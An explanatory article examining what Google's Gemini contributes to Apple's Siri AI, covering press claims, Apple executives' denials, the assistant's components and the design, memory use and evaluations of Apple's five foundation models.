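# What Google's Gemini does and does not do in Apple's Siri AI

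## What the report said and the background to it

On 10 August 2026 the Irish technology trade site TechCentral.ie reported that Apple would not build Google's Gemini technology directly into Siri AI. Siri is the voice assistant that Apple has shipped on its phones since 2011. Siri AI is the rebuilt version, which Apple announced in June 2026 and released as a beta that September. Apple (2026) described it as answering questions from the web, finding things in the user's own messages, mail and photos, and carrying out actions inside apps. Gemini is Google's name for both its large AI models and an assistant of its own. In January the two companies had announced that Apple's next AI models would be "based on" Gemini. Apple had not reversed that plan, although the headline about keeping Gemini out of Siri made it look that way. The explanation depends on what it means for one company's AI to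 be inside another company's product.

### The claims

TechCentral.ie's *Gemini technology won't be directly built into Siri AI* (2026) is four paragraphs long and relies almost entirely on Apple's statements. Its main claim is that Siri AI uses Apple's own AI models and has no Gemini software or Google search function embedded in it. Apple developed part of these models with Google, drew on "technology from the Gemini models", and used the outputs of advanced Gemini models to improve its own. According to TechCentral.ie, the final versions are Apple's work.

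According to the report, the user's device handles simple tasks and Apple's own cloud handles harder ones. Only the most computationally intensive tasks may go to Google infrastructure, and Apple promises that its privacy protection applies there too. In this account, some of the underlying technology comes from Google, but Apple is in charge of fitting Siri AI into iOS (the iPhone's operating system), connecting it to apps, protecting privacy and deciding how Siri produces its answers.

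TechCentral.ie described the cooperation as limited to model development and training methods, but two paragraphs later it said that Google's computers handle some requests. Running a finished model for users is neither development nor training. The phrase "technology from the Gemini models" is also vague. It appears alongside the outputs, so it presumably means something else, but it could mean anything from a training recipe to a copy of a model. The phrase "part of" understates what Apple has acknowledged. On its machine-learning research site, Apple described all five of its current models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

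The piece ends with a one-word credit to Emerce, a Dutch trade site for digital business, but searches in Dutch and English found no matching Emerce article. If the English text is a translation, wording such as "directly" and "part of" may be the translator's and not Apple's, and TechCentral.ie did not quote Apple at enough length to settle this. That is a good reason to check the claims against Apple's own words rather than rely on the phrasing of the August piece.

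The headline's future tense is misleading as well. "Won't be", along with the text's remark that Apple's use of Gemini "has now become clear", suggests a new decision or disclosure. But Apple executives had described the same design to reporters nine weeks earlier, on 8 June, as MacRumors reported the next day in *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). By 14 June, Robert, a member of the Dutch Apple forum MacFreak, had posted a long stretch of the executives' remarks in English with a Dutch translation, in *De uitleg over de samenwerking met Google voor Siri AI*. The future tense does suit the release, which was still five weeks away. iPhone owners in Ireland and the Netherlands would have to wait longer, since Apple had said in June that it would not at first offer Siri AI on iPhones in the European Union.

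### Models, weights and inference

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that its developer trains on a very large and varied body of data and then adapts to many jobs, such as summarising mail, answering questions or drafting a reply. Apple calls its own the Apple Foundation Models, or AFM. Siri AI is a product, not a model, and combines an interface, software that decides what to do with each request, access to the user's apps and data, and several models that interpret requests and write text.

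A model is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters. One of the models that Apple runs on the phone has 3 billion of them. To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers and combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. This produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. The computer picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Engineers call this use of a finished model inference. During training, which comes earlier, a computer compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this an enormous number of times.

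In symbols, a model is a function

*y* = *f*(*x*; *θ*)

where *x* is the request, *y* the answer, *θ* the weights and *f* the design, meaning the pattern of calculations that connects them. Training chooses *θ*. Inference keeps *θ* fixed and works out *y* for each new *x*.

The notation separates the ways Google could have helped. Google could have given Apple *θ*, the weights of a Gemini model, to use or train further. It could have supplied many examples of *y*, answers from a Gemini model, for Apple to train its own *θ* on. Or it could have supplied only the computers for training or inference. (Google could also have shared *f*, but that would be a weaker connection, since today's large language models already have much of their design in common.) All of these would fit the words "based on Gemini" to some degree, and none involves installing a Google app on anyone's phone.

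### Two things called Gemini

Google's naming causes part of the confusion. Gemini is both a series of AI models and the assistant on Android phones that is equivalent to Siri. *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (Lovejoy, 2026) points out that Google often drops the word "Assistant" and calls the assistant simply Gemini. Apple has separate names for its assistant, Siri AI, and its models, the Apple Foundation Models. Using "Gemini models" for Google's family of models and "Gemini assistant" for the product that runs on them helps keep the two distinct.

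Two June headlines that seem to conflict are compatible, because one concerns the models and the other concerns the assistant. On 8 June 2026, Dotson (2026) published *Apple debuts Siri AI as a more personal assistant built on Gemini*. A day later, a MacRumors headline reported that Apple's models contained "none" of the Gemini assistant. The August headline is harder to place, because "Gemini technology" could refer to either the models or the assistant.

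Other companies' AI can also reach an iPhone in ways unrelated to how Apple built Siri AI. Google announced in *Bringing the latest Gemini models to Apple developers* (2026) that developers of apps for Apple devices can now call Gemini models in Google's cloud through Apple's own programming tools. An app that does this sends its requests to a real Gemini model, but the app maker chooses whether to do so. By early 2025, Apple had also linked the old Siri to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. ChatGPT keeps its own name there, and the user knows that another company's AI is answering. Apple's arrangement with Google for Siri AI is different, and no on-screen label explains it.

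### From the promised Siri to the August report

Two years before the report, on 10 June 2024, Apple (2024) introduced Apple Intelligence, its name for the AI features of its operating systems, at its yearly developers' conference. It promised a more personal Siri that would know the user's own context and act inside apps. Siri would also eventually become aware of what was on the screen, according to iMore's *The era of Apple Intelligence is here*. Apple gave no exact date in writing, but the new Siri was understood to be arriving in the coming months, according to TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri*.

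In a statement to the Apple commentary site Daring Fireball on 7 March 2025, Apple said its more personalized Siri features would take "longer than we thought" and that it now expected to roll them out "in the coming year" (*Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, 2025). A week later, the software developer Simon Willison quoted a Bloomberg report on leaked details of internal Apple meetings (*Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, 2025). According to that report, the head of the Siri group had told staff that the technology worked properly only between two-thirds and 80% of the time. Even at 80%, one request in five goes wrong, which is a lot for software meant to send messages and change files on someone's behalf.

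Google's name came up that summer. Abdullahi (2025), in *Apple Weighs Using Google’s Gemini to Reinvent Siri*, relayed a report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman that Apple had opened talks about using Gemini models in a redesigned Siri. A further Gurman report, that Siri would rely at least partly on Gemini, led the German technology site heise online to put the question in a headline: *New Siri: How much Google is in Apple's new assistant?*

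The companies confirmed the deal on 12 January 2026 in a joint statement that Google (2026) published on its blog. Under a multi-year collaboration, the next generation of Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Those models would "help power" future Apple Intelligence features, including a more personalised Siri due the same year. Apple had judged Google's technology "the most capable foundation" for its models. Apple Intelligence would keep running on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for handling AI requests on servers without storing the data.

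According to that statement, Gemini models are the basis of Apple's models, and Apple's models help to power Siri. Much of the coverage left out the middle step, which is easy to miss. Nusca (2026), in *Apple will use Google Gemini to power Siri*, went straight from Gemini to Siri. The education company DeepLearning.AI went further and merged the two sets of models in its headline, *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*. Liedtke (2026), in *‘Apple Intelligence,’ powered by Gemini, marks a ‘major validation moment for Google,’*, was closer to the text, saying that Apple would draw on Gemini technology to customise its own features. The guesswork is understandable, since "based on" can have any of these meanings and the companies gave no technical details to narrow it down.

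Apple's wording had changed by the time it announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026. Its press release on the assistant credited "the next generation of Apple Foundation Models" and mentioned neither Google nor Gemini. In a technical account published the same day, Apple named Google as a collaborator but still did not name Gemini. The trade site TelcoNews, however, wrote that the models were built in collaboration with "Google and its Gemini models". *Apple tries again on AI, turns to Google for help* (2026), an AFP story in The Express Tribune, presented the whole overhaul as a second attempt after the setback of 2024. Willison (2026) had resolved to believe nothing Apple announced until he saw it working, but he thought the new Siri was at least feasible because Apple was licensing "a custom Gemini-derived model" that it could run on its own servers.

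Willison's reading is the one that is hard to reconcile with the August report. In the ordinary technical sense, a model derived from Gemini is one that began as a Gemini model.

### "Based on" but not "built in"

Apple agreed in January that its models would be based on Gemini. By August, TechCentral.ie was summarizing Apple's position as saying that Gemini was not built in. Whether the two positions contradict each other depends on what Apple took from Google.

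TechCentral.ie's sentence about Apple's "own AI models" would be true in two different cases. In one, Apple receives a copy of a Gemini model's weights, trains them further on its own data and compresses the result to suit its own chips. Apple could fairly call the finished model its own, since no one else would have it, but the model would also contain Gemini in about as strong a sense as a model can. In the other, Apple starts from random weights and uses Gemini models only as a source of good answers to learn from. Apple could call that model its own too, and "based on" would still be defensible, though it would slightly overstate Google's part. The sentence doesn't show which case applies, which is most of what a curious reader would want to know.

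"Built in" therefore needs splitting up. There are at least five things it could mean, and the answer need not be the same for each:

1. Software: Google's program code runs as part of Siri AI, for example the code with which the Gemini app takes a request and displays the answer. TechCentral.ie reported that there is none.
2. Knowledge source: Siri AI looks up its facts in Google Search. TechCentral.ie reported that no Google search function is embedded. Google Search is on the iPhone regardless, since Google pays Apple more than $20 billion a year, by Liedtke's account, to be the preferred search engine there. What matters is whether the assistant draws on it.
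3. Weights: the numbers inside Apple's models are Gemini's numbers, either unchanged or as the starting point for further training. TechCentral.ie's wording leaves this open.
4. Training material: Apple trained its models on answers that Gemini models produced, a method that researchers call distillation. TechCentral.ie reported that Apple did use Gemini outputs in this way.
5. Computers: requests to Siri AI run on machines in Google's data centres, whoever made the model. TechCentral.ie reported that this can happen, but only for the heaviest tasks.

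## Which parts of the assistant are Apple's own

Apple has been most direct about the software and the knowledge source, which both belong more to the assistant than to the model behind it. The assistant is the software around the model. It gathers the information needed for an answer, selects a model, calls on apps to carry out actions and presents the result. For example, even a very good model can only guess when a particular person's plane lands, because that fact was never in its training data. The assistant has to find the flight number, look up the flight and pass what it finds to the model with the question. A company could write this software itself and get the model from another company, or do the reverse.

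### The four denials

On 8 June 2026, after the keynote at Apple's developers' conference, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, explained the design to reporters. Amar Subramanya, who runs AI at Apple, Mike Rockwell, who runs Siri, and the software executive Sebastien Marineau-Mes joined him. 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* has the fullest transcript. Federighi started with what Apple does not use. Taken literally, his denials cover only the Gemini app's code, the models that Google offers its customers, Google's way of running those models, and Google Search as the source of facts.

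Client code is the part of a service that runs on the user's own device, in this case the Gemini app. Federighi said that "none of that client code is part of how we run on iOS". His claim doesn't cover software on servers, or any tools that Google's engineers may have supplied for training. It is the easiest of his claims for outsiders to check, because the software is on every updated iPhone and some people take each release apart. Code from Google's app would be hard to hide from them. *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (MacRumors, 2026) reports that one of them, known as pdfu, found in Apple's private iOS 27 code an unannounced mechanism for adding Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

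Federighi said Apple uses "none of the models that Google deploys to their customers". That rules out the Gemini models in Google's own app and those that developers pay to use, but not a version of Gemini that Google prepared for Apple alone. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) seems to have understood him that way. It reported that Apple relies on Google AI models, but different ones from those Google uses. This is a paraphrase, and the words it quotes from Federighi don't go that far. But later in the same talk he called Apple's server models "the product of our collaboration with Google", and his denial leaves open how much of Gemini went into them.

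He also said that Apple does not use "the infrastructure and means by which they deploy models to their customers". A business that uses Gemini in the normal way sends each request to Google, whose software runs the model and returns the answer. Apple says it bypasses that service, but some Siri requests still reach Google's data centres. Subramanya told the same reporters that Apple had extended Private Cloud Compute to Nvidia chips in Google's cloud for its most capable model.

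Federighi said that Apple does not use Google Search "or anything like that as the foundation of our system". The word "foundation" does not rule out a smaller use of Google's results, though he did not suggest there was one. He was also describing only where Siri AI looks up facts. Apple has acknowledged refining models with Gemini outputs, so those models probably absorbed some facts from Gemini during training.

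"The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none," Federighi concluded. If "assistant" means the software around a model, that is a fair summary. The MacRumors headline the next day applied his "none" to Apple's models, which confuses the models with the software around them. TechCentral.ie's August report repeated the denials about software and search almost exactly, but it dropped Federighi's qualification about models and said simply that Siri AI uses Apple's own.

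### The parts Apple described

Federighi then described the parts of Siri AI, starting with what users see, which he called the assistant experience. It consists of the panel that opens at the top of the iPhone screen, the writing tools, and a new Siri app that keeps past conversations. Behind it is the System Orchestrator, which Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* describes as a layer that coordinates the flow of data among the other parts. According to MacRumors, it chooses between a model on the phone and one in Apple's cloud based on how complex the request is and how much personal context it needs. Federighi called the orchestrator "key to the privacy architecture", presumably because it controls what leaves the phone.

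The orchestrator uses the Spotlight Semantic Index to find the user's own content. Spotlight is Apple's search tool for the device, and a semantic index matches items by meaning as well as by exact wording. Such an index typically converts each item into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and then looks for the items closest to the request. A search for a restaurant tip can then find a message that doesn't contain the word "restaurant". Apple gave that example, along with finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email. The index covers other companies' apps only if their developers connect them to Spotlight.

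On-screen context gives Siri AI whatever the user is looking at, so that it can interpret "this" in a request such as "add this to my notes". The App Toolbox holds actions that Siri AI can perform inside apps, such as drafting an email or sharing a set of photos. Developers make their apps' content and actions available to Siri through a framework called App Intents. Apparently, an app can't call another app's actions directly, and Siri or Shortcuts, Apple's automation tool, has to coordinate them. That was the premise of one question in a developer Q&A that Apple published. In its June press release, Apple described both the index and the toolbox as working entirely on the device.

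Siri AI gets facts about the wider world from Apple's World Knowledge Service. The software first retrieves relevant, current text, and the model then writes its answer from that text instead of relying only on its training, a method engineers call grounding. Federighi said that Apple had built the service over many years, but Bloomberg Law's *Apple Planning AI Web Search Tool for Siri to Rival OpenAI* (2025) had reported nine months earlier that Apple was still working on a new system, known internally as World Knowledge Answers. Both could be true if Apple could already search the web and added the written answers later.

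Some evidence from outside the press session supports this part of Apple's account. Apple runs its own web crawler, Applebot, a program that fetches web pages. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Apple added a passage about AI to the crawler's documentation on the day of the keynote. In it, Apple tells website owners that it may use the crawled pages for up-to-date answers to world-knowledge questions in Siri, with links to sources, and explains how to opt out. According to a separate Apple notice, *Search & Privacy*, such lookups send limited information to Apple, which does not associate it with the user. This is decent evidence that Apple has its own source of web knowledge and uses it for Siri, though it doesn't rule out Apple also buying information from others.

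### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks, "When does my sister's flight land, and will it rain there?" The sequence below is an illustration based on Apple's descriptions, and the actual software may follow a different order.

1. The user holds the side button and speaks. Apple's assistant experience opens, and an Apple speech model on the phone turns the sound into text.
2. Apple's System Orchestrator takes the text. The answer depends on personal information (which flight, and where "there" is) and on facts that change by the hour.
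3. Apple's Spotlight Semantic Index finds a message that the sister sent last week, with a flight number and the word "Lisbon". If the message were already open, on-screen context could supply it without a search.
4. Apple's World Knowledge Service looks up the flight and returns an arrival time of 18:40.
5. Apple's App Toolbox runs an action in the Weather app, which returns the evening forecast for Lisbon. (The World Knowledge Service could probably supply this too.)
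6. The orchestrator passes the question and the findings to one of Apple's models, on the phone or in Private Cloud Compute. The model writes: "She lands in Lisbon at 18:40, and it will probably be raining."
7. The assistant experience displays the sentence, and another Apple model on the phone reads it aloud.

Apple says none of the parts used in these steps are Google's. Google contributed earlier to the model that writes the answer, when the two companies worked together on Apple's models. A much harder request could also run on machines in Google's cloud, though this one probably wouldn't need to.

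Apple's demonstrations combined the parts in much the same way. Tom's Guide's *Apple's Craig Federighi on Siri AI* recounts that at the press session, Rockwell asked what everyone was bringing to a potluck lunch, and Siri AI collected the answers from separate text messages. He then asked which drinks would go with the food, and Siri AI used the World Knowledge Service to find out. Scientific American reported that in the keynote, Siri planned a party for a World Cup match. It took the schedule from the internet, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's messages and drafted an invitation for a group chat.

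These demonstrations were staged. Bloomberg's Mark Gurman tried the beta that month and found it functional but slow, with cancelled queries and misunderstood requests, according to The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri*. These faults could come from the orchestrator as easily as from a model, so a better Google model would not necessarily fix them.

### ChatGPT inside Siri

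The ChatGPT extension is a clear example of another company's assistant being available inside Siri. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, dated December 2025, describes how it worked before iOS 27. Users first had to turn the extension on. If a request named ChatGPT, Siri sent it straight to OpenAI. Otherwise, Siri checked whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer and, if so, asked the user's permission to send the request. Users could turn that confirmation off.

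OpenAI received the request, any attachments, and details such as the time zone, device type and language, but not the user's IP address. For people without a ChatGPT account, Apple's terms barred OpenAI from training on the requests, and from storing them unless the law required it. For people who signed in, OpenAI's policies applied. OpenAI owned both the model and the service running it.

iOS 27 keeps the link but gives ChatGPT less of a role. Under Siri AI, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, the user must explicitly ask for ChatGPT before anything goes to it, and can no longer turn off the confirmation. OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence* gives the same instructions. OpenAI was already unhappy that users had to call ChatGPT by name and that its answers appeared in cramped windows, and by June it was preparing possible legal action, The Next Web reported, citing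 Bloomberg.

Users can also reach ChatGPT through the new Siri app. In the June beta, Mendes found that a user can press and hold the text field, tap "Ask…" and choose between Siri and ChatGPT (*Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch*). On a Mac, the field then changes to "Ask ChatGPT", according to iGeeksBlog's *I tried using ChatGPT inside the new Siri AI app*. Neither assistant can see what the user has said to the other, and Mendes found no way to make ChatGPT the default. ChatGPT gets what the user chooses to send, whereas Siri AI can search the user's messages and mail.

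### Choosing Gemini as an add-on

For much of 2026 it looked as if Google's Gemini would join ChatGPT there. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) relayed a May Bloomberg report that a feature called Extensions would let users pick their AI service. Apple left Extensions out of the June keynote, but The Next Web reported that the framework was in the beta. Apple had built a settings panel and an App Store section for it, switched both off, and held talks with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about access. The mechanism pdfu found in September would let Claude appear in Siri just as ChatGPT does. AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) reached the same conclusion from the code.

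Code in a beta shows what Apple has prepared, but Apple may not release it. Apple's iOS 27 instructions describe only one extension, ChatGPT, and none of these reports shows that users can choose Gemini within Siri AI.

In November, *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* (Hardy, 2026) reported that the test version of iOS 27.3 lets developers begin connecting their apps to Siri AI. Developers can add custom actions and multi-step skills, but they can't submit the results to the App Store until spring (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers*). This gives Siri AI more apps to work with, but it does not let the user replace Siri AI with a different assistant.

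If Apple offers Gemini as an extension, users who choose it will presumably send requests through Google's own service to a model that Google deploys to its customers. Federighi's denials on both points would be false for that option. They could still be true of Siri AI itself, which was the subject of TechCentral.ie's report and would still answer users who hadn't chosen Gemini.

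## Apple's five models and how they work

Apple's five models make up the third generation of the Apple Foundation Models, AFM 3. Apple described all of them on its research site on 8 June 2026, the day of the keynote.

| Model | Parameters | Main tasks | Chip | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | Everyday text tasks, understanding images | Apple's | The user's device |
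| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion active | Siri's new voices, dictation, text and images | Apple's, newer and more powerful ones only | The user's device |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Not disclosed | General requests that go to a server | Apple's | Private Cloud Compute |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Not disclosed | Creating and editing images | Apple's | Private Cloud Compute |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Not disclosed | Complex reasoning, tasks that involve using tools | Nvidia's | Private Cloud Compute, on machines in Google Cloud |

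AFM 3 Core is dense, meaning it uses all of its weights for everything it generates. Apple presented it as the successor to its existing 3-billion-parameter model. AFM 3 Core Advanced has nearly seven times as many weights but uses only a small part of them at once.

Many devices run only Core. In a developer forum thread, *Foundation Model Variation within the same iOS different hardware*, an Apple employee listed the devices that can run Core Advanced: the iPhone Air, iPhone 17 Pro and 17 Pro Max, iPads with an M4 chip or later, Macs with an M3 or later, and the Vision Pro with an M5. The iPads and Macs also need at least 12 GB of memory. Two iPhones with the same version of iOS can therefore run on-device models of very different sizes, so the results of testing Siri AI on one may not apply to the other.

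### Why a large model strains a phone

A phone keeps its apps, photos and files in flash storage, which is large but slow to read. Its working memory is much faster but much smaller, and the operating system, every open app and any AI model have to share it. The iPhones that run Core Advanced have 12 GB of working memory. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* notes that running a 20-billion-parameter model on such a phone is difficult.

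A dense model uses every weight to generate each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the weights stayed in flash storage, the phone would have to read the entire model again for each token. At ten tokens a second, a 5 GB model would require reading 50 GB a second. Developers avoid this by loading the whole model into working memory and keeping it there.

Many large models reduce computation with a design called mixture of experts. It splits parts of the model into blocks called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The next token may need different experts, so all of them normally have to stay in working memory, even the many that are idle.

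Shams (2026), in *Paging the Experts*, measured what happens if the experts stay in flash instead. The test ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an openly available mixture-of-experts model with about 35 billion parameters, on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The model has 40 layers, each with 256 experts, and uses eight per layer for each token. Each token therefore needs 320 experts, so the phone must read 540 MiB (about 566 MB) from flash if none of them is already in working memory. The phone generated two to three tokens a second on a very short prompt and about two a second in longer runs, which is slower than most people read.

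Keeping recently used experts in working memory helped only when enough memory was reserved. Shams recorded which experts the model needed on five prompts and then simulated different amounts of reserved memory. With 512 MiB and a rule of discarding the least recently used expert, the needed expert was never in memory, because the space held 303 experts and the model always used at least 312 others before returning to the same one. With 576 MiB, the needed expert was in memory 39% of the time. Better-tuned code would probably run faster than this one researcher's software, but the measurements fit Apple's stated reason for avoiding the standard design, that flash is too slow for swapping weights token by token.

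### Choosing experts once per prompt

Apple's solution is to choose much less often. Core Advanced uses a technique that Hou, Chen and colleagues, most of whom worked at Apple, described in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025). Pruning means removing weights from a model to make it smaller and faster. Ordinary pruning happens once, before release, and every user gets the same reduced model. Instruction-Following Pruning keeps the full model and selects weights from it anew for each prompt. A request for computer code and a question about history then get different small models, both taken from the same large one.

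The technique works on the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that hold most of a model's weights. For an input *X*, such a block calculates

*F*(*X*) = *σ*(*XW*₁)*W*₂

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of weights and *σ* is a fixed function that the computer applies to each number in between. Instruction-Following Pruning adds a mask *m*, a list with one entry for each of those in-between numbers:

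*F*(*X*, *m*) = (*σ*(*XW*₁) ⊙ *m*)*W*₂

The sign ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Wherever the mask has a zero, the matching column of *W*₁ and row of *W*₂ have no effect on the result, so the computer doesn't need to load them. A separate, much smaller model reads the prompt and sets the mask, leaving a fixed number of entries above zero. The mask then stays the same for the whole answer.

Hou and colleagues trained the small model and the large one together. They cut texts into chunks and used each chunk to choose the weights for predicting the next chunk, so the small model learned which weights suit which kind of text. They then trained both models on several million examples of instructions and answers.

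The results were good for the amount of computation involved. A 9-billion-parameter model pruned to 3 billion for each prompt averaged 42.0 on coding tests, against 34.3 for an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model and 44.2 for a full 9-billion-parameter one. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, the three scored 36.7, 31.8 and 37.3. The ordinary small model scored lower even though it had trained on nearly twice as much text. The pruned model closed less of the gap with the full one on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, where it scored 31.3 against 38.6.

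The pruned model's speed was also close to that of the small model. With a prompt of 4,000 tokens, it began its answer after 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary small model and 0.85 for the full one. Choosing and loading the weights took about a tenth of a second. But Hou and colleagues measured this on graphics processors, not on a phone reading from flash. They also never used less than a quarter of a model's weights, whereas Core Advanced uses between a fifth and a twentieth. Their experiments support using one selection of weights for a whole answer, but not everything Apple has since built on that idea.

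### How Core Advanced handles a prompt

Apple changed the technique in several ways for the finished product. Core Advanced selects whole experts, and it can revise the selection partway through an answer. From Apple's description, the sequence is roughly this:

1. The full model stays in flash. Working memory holds the shared experts, which every request uses.
2. A prompt arrives, and a small dense block processes it and selects a set of routed experts, the ones that only some requests need.
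3. The phone copies those experts from flash into working memory. Together with the shared ones, they form an ordinary dense model of 1 to 4 billion parameters.
4. This smaller model writes the answer token by token, without fetching new weights each time.
5. At intervals, the dense block selects again, and the phone fetches any experts it now needs.

A high proportion of shared experts keeps the copying to a minimum. The research paper suggests that Apple could do this because much of the model seems to be useful for almost anything. Hou and colleagues found that very different prompts led to similar selections in the lowest layers of their model, and that the selections diverged higher up. For prompts from the same field, such as two sets of programming questions, the selections overlapped heavily throughout the model.

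Selecting experts again during an answer is a compromise between selecting them once and selecting them for every token. A long reply might begin with a summary and end with a table of figures, and experts that suited the summary may not suit the table. Selecting every so often is less flexible than selecting for every token, but it greatly reduces how much data must be fetched. If a phone had to fetch 540 MiB of experts once every 32 tokens instead of for each one, the average would fall to about 17 MiB per token.

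Apple also presets how many of the model's parameters are active for each feature. The new voices and dictation use 1 billion, while harder tasks can use up to 4 billion. The phone can add the extra weights to those it has already loaded. This lets Apple use one model for many features instead of keeping several on the phone.

MacStories pointed out that the pruning paper dates from January 2025, a year before Apple and Google announced their deal. 9to5Mac recalled an Apple study from a few years earlier that swapped parts of a model between flash and working memory. The design of Core Advanced, the *f* in the earlier notation, therefore looks like Apple's own work rather than Google's. This doesn't show where the weights came from, because the published method starts from a dense model that has already been trained.

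### How much memory it takes

Apple has not said how many bits Core Advanced uses per weight, but its previous on-device model is a reasonable guide. Apple trained that model with 2-bit quantization-aware training, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), its technical report on that generation. Quantization means rounding the weights so that each needs less space. With 2 bits, a weight can take only four values (before any scaling), compared with more than 65,000 at the 16 bits developers commonly use for training. Rounding this coarse would normally make a model much worse. Quantization-aware training limits the harm by applying the rounding during training, so that the weights adjust to the errors.

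If Core Advanced also uses 2 bits per weight, and 8 bits make a byte, the sums are:

- Whole model: 20 billion × 2 bits = 40 billion bits = 5 GB
- Smallest active part: 1 billion × 2 bits = 0.25 GB
- Largest active part: 4 billion × 2 bits = 1 GB

At 16 bits per weight, the whole model would take 40 GB, more than three times the working memory of the phones that run it. Compressed to 5 GB, it would still fill about two-fifths of that memory, but the active part needs at most a twelfth. If the smaller AFM 3 Core is compressed to the same degree, its 3 billion weights take 0.75 GB, so the two on-device models differ much more in storage than in working memory.

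An outside measurement supports the guess. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) studied Core Advanced on a MacBook Pro in October. Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering, so he didn't open any of Apple's model files. He instead used tools that come with macOS to record which files the system read, how much memory it used and how much power it drew. The file containing the experts was 4.95 GB, or almost exactly 2 bits for each of 20 billion parameters.

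Shortly after a long request, the whole system used 2.0 GiB of working memory. A separate process with two small safety models, which apparently screen requests, used 0.7 GiB of this. The remaining 1.3 GiB is somewhat more than the calculated amount, but it also covered an image encoder and other supporting parts. An open model of the same class used about 15 GiB on the same Mac. Simon also found that Core Advanced selected new experts about every 32 tokens, or roughly once per long sentence.

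Core Advanced used about a third of the energy of the best open model in the test, but it came last of four models on a set of 20 mathematics problems. Twenty problems are too few to rank the models precisely, but the result is consistent with Apple's guide for developers, which, as Simon reported, advises against using the on-device model for basic maths, code and logical reasoning. The guide recommends the model for jobs such as summarising, classifying and rewriting text. Apple has a much larger system for harder requests, and a voice assistant mostly needs to do simple jobs quickly.

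### The server models

Servers can keep a complete model in working memory, so AFM 3 Cloud doesn't need the flash arrangement. It uses an improved version of Parallel-Track Mixture-of-Experts, a design that Apple introduced in 2025, before its deal with Google. The model consists of several tracks that work side by side and exchange results only occasionally, so the chips spend less time waiting for one another. Within the tracks, the model chooses experts for each token in the usual way. Some layers process the whole text and others only the nearby part, which reduces computation on long requests. Apple said this year's changes made training steadier and improved the model's recall of details from the text it is working on.

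ADM 3 Cloud's base model creates images, handles general editing and makes Genmoji, Apple's custom emoji. For particular features, Apple adds adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model for one job. One adapter is for Spatial Reframing, an editing tool in Photos. Others let users change part of an image by touching it or personalise pictures in the Image Playground app.

Apple disclosed the least about AFM 3 Cloud Pro. It named the model's tasks and said it had optimised the model for Nvidia's chips, but it did not describe the model's size or design. This makes it harder to work out how much of Google's technology is in Siri AI, because Cloud Pro is Apple's most capable model and the only one that runs on Google's machines.

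### Apple's evaluations

Apple tested the models by having its own human graders judge whether each answer followed the instructions, whether it was true and how well it presented the material. For prompts with pictures, they also judged how well the model had understood the image. In the side-by-side tests, graders compared a new model's answer with its 2025 predecessor's answer to the same prompt.

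| New model and test | New one preferred | 2025 one preferred | No preference | New one's share when graders had a preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 66% |
| AFM 3 Core, images | Not given | Not given | Not given | Over 61% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% | 88% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 80% |

Apple published how often graders preferred each model, and in the remaining cases they had no preference. The last column leaves those cases out, except that the figure for Core on images is Apple's own. Core did better on text than on images, though without this adjustment it would seem to have done worse (45.6% against 61%). The server model improved far more than the small on-device one, but on images, graders had no preference between the old and new server models more than half the time.

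In a second kind of test, graders scored each answer on its own. Overall satisfaction with AFM 3 Cloud was about 36% higher than with its predecessor, and its score for following instructions was 21% higher. Satisfaction with AFM 3 Cloud Pro was about 10% higher than with AFM 3 Cloud for text answers and 14% higher for image understanding. Apple also reported a 14% improvement in mathematics. These are relative gains, and Apple didn't publish the scores behind them, so a 10% gain could mean a rise from 50 to 55 or from 80 to 88.

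Apple did not say how many prompts or graders it used, or whether the graders knew which model wrote each answer. It tested text in four groups of languages and reported that AFM 3 Cloud led in all of them, so the gain is unlikely to come from English alone. The image comparisons were only in English. The new server model is very likely better than the old one, given the margin of 64.7% to 8.7%, even if Apple's staff leaned a little towards the newer answers.

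Apple published speech evaluations for Core Advanced but no text or image results. There is therefore no official figure comparing its written answers with those of the smaller Core, and buyers can't tell from Apple's results whether a more expensive iPhone gives better text answers.

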